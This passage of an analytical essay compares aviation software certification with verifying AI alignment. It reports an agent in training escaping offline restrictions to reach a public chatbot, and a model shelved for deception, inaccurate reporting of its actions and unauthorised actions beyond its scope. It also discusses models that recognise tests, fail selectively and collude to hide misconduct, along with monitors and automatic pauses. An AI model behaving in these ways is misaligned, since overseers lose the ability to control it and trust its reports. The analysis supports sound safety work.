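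The guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, resemble aviation practice in two respects. Some concern the development process, like most of DO-178C. Developers should avoid rewarding hacks, clean up the training tasks with both AI agents and manual review, and store tamper-proof records of what agents did. Others limit the damage, as run-time assurance does. Developers should isolate the training environment, attack it themselves to find gaps, monitor the agents live, and have a system that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The description includes no requirement to show that the model has no hidden goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which followed in November, explains the emphasis. The company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what its models can access and do.

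An incident eight days before the guidelines appeared shows that such limits still fell far short of those on the taxiing aircraft. On 20 September, an agent in training got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Engineers could use the aircraft's speed and heading to calculate how late Cofer's monitor could act and still let it brake on the tarmac, but nobody can calculate how late an agent on the internet can be stopped and harm still be prevented. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which makes that calculation less necessary.

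Certification also involves a reviewer who does not sell the product. OpenAI says its own safety advisers may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a further proposal from the company's leaders to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concentrate on monitorability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what part governments might play. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published for its own models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body for early 2027,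 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Aviation standards such as DO-178C also came from industry committees, but a government agency decides whether an applicant has met them.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users. Mint also reports that it sometimes relied on outside tools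 when this was unsafe.

The testers found unwanted behaviour, which was enough to stop the release, so no one had to prove that anything was absent. This works only for behaviour that a model shows under test. If GPT-6.1 Astra had recognised the tests and reported its actions truthfully in them, it would have passed.

An engineer who finds surplus code such as line 7 can delete it, but OpenAI could not remove GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping from the finished model. The overstepping seems to have been linked to an improvement, since the model was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. In the two-neuron network, the same weights produce both the right output and the wrong one, and something similar may be true of GPT-6.1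 Astra. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, after which it will have to repeat the tests, because this training can introduce new faults.

OpenAI's bar was also a matter of degree, because it compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. A Level A program with one known unintended function does not pass merely because the previous version had two. The comparison can reveal whether the newer model is worse without showing that GPT-6 Astra was good enough, and AISI's simulated attacks give some reason to doubt that it was.

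### Differences from an aircraft component

GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its scope, which is a good example of a requirement that nobody can write out in full. "Do only what the user has authorised" is sensible, but whether a request to fix a program also authorises installing a new library depends on the user, the company's rules and what the library does. As with the pedestrian classifier, reviewers can recognise clear violations but cannot list the correct answer for every case.

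A general-purpose agent also has a much wider range of tasks than a runway detector. Developers of a runway detector can at least try to define the operational design domain that EASA asks for. A general-purpose agent has no such domain, since customers buy it for tasks that the developer did not foresee. Restricting it to listed tasks would make it easier to support the claim that it has no unintended functions, but would remove much of its value. Some companies may accept that restriction for a particular use, such as an agent that only sorts invoices. Certification is a better guide to verifying alignment in that case, because the safety case can be about the invoice system.

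The most serious problem with the analogy is that a model might choose when to fail, whereas aviation methods assume that faults do not. If a model did, failure-free hours would be weak evidence about future hours, and redundancy would fail in the cases where it matters most. Three copies of a model with the same hidden goal might all stay silent about the same misconduct because each could predict what the others would do. The F-16 pilot who tried to exceed the limits was a closer match, but he wasn't trying to make the safety system look as if it worked. Someone who tests a possibly deceptive model has to assume an opponent, as a security engineer does.

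The certification model is still useful if we assume an opponent. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, requiring a written argument, using an outside reviewer and limiting damage all make sense against an opponent, perhaps more than against a careless programmer. Test coverage, failure rates and redundancy transfer badly, because they depend on the system being indifferent to the people who test it.

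Under DO-178C, software that meets complete safety requirements and does nothing else is safe to fly, but the equivalent argument may not show that an AI model is safe. In the December proposal that InfoCom describes, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, even a developer who proved that a model had no hidden goal would still need to limit the model's capabilities.
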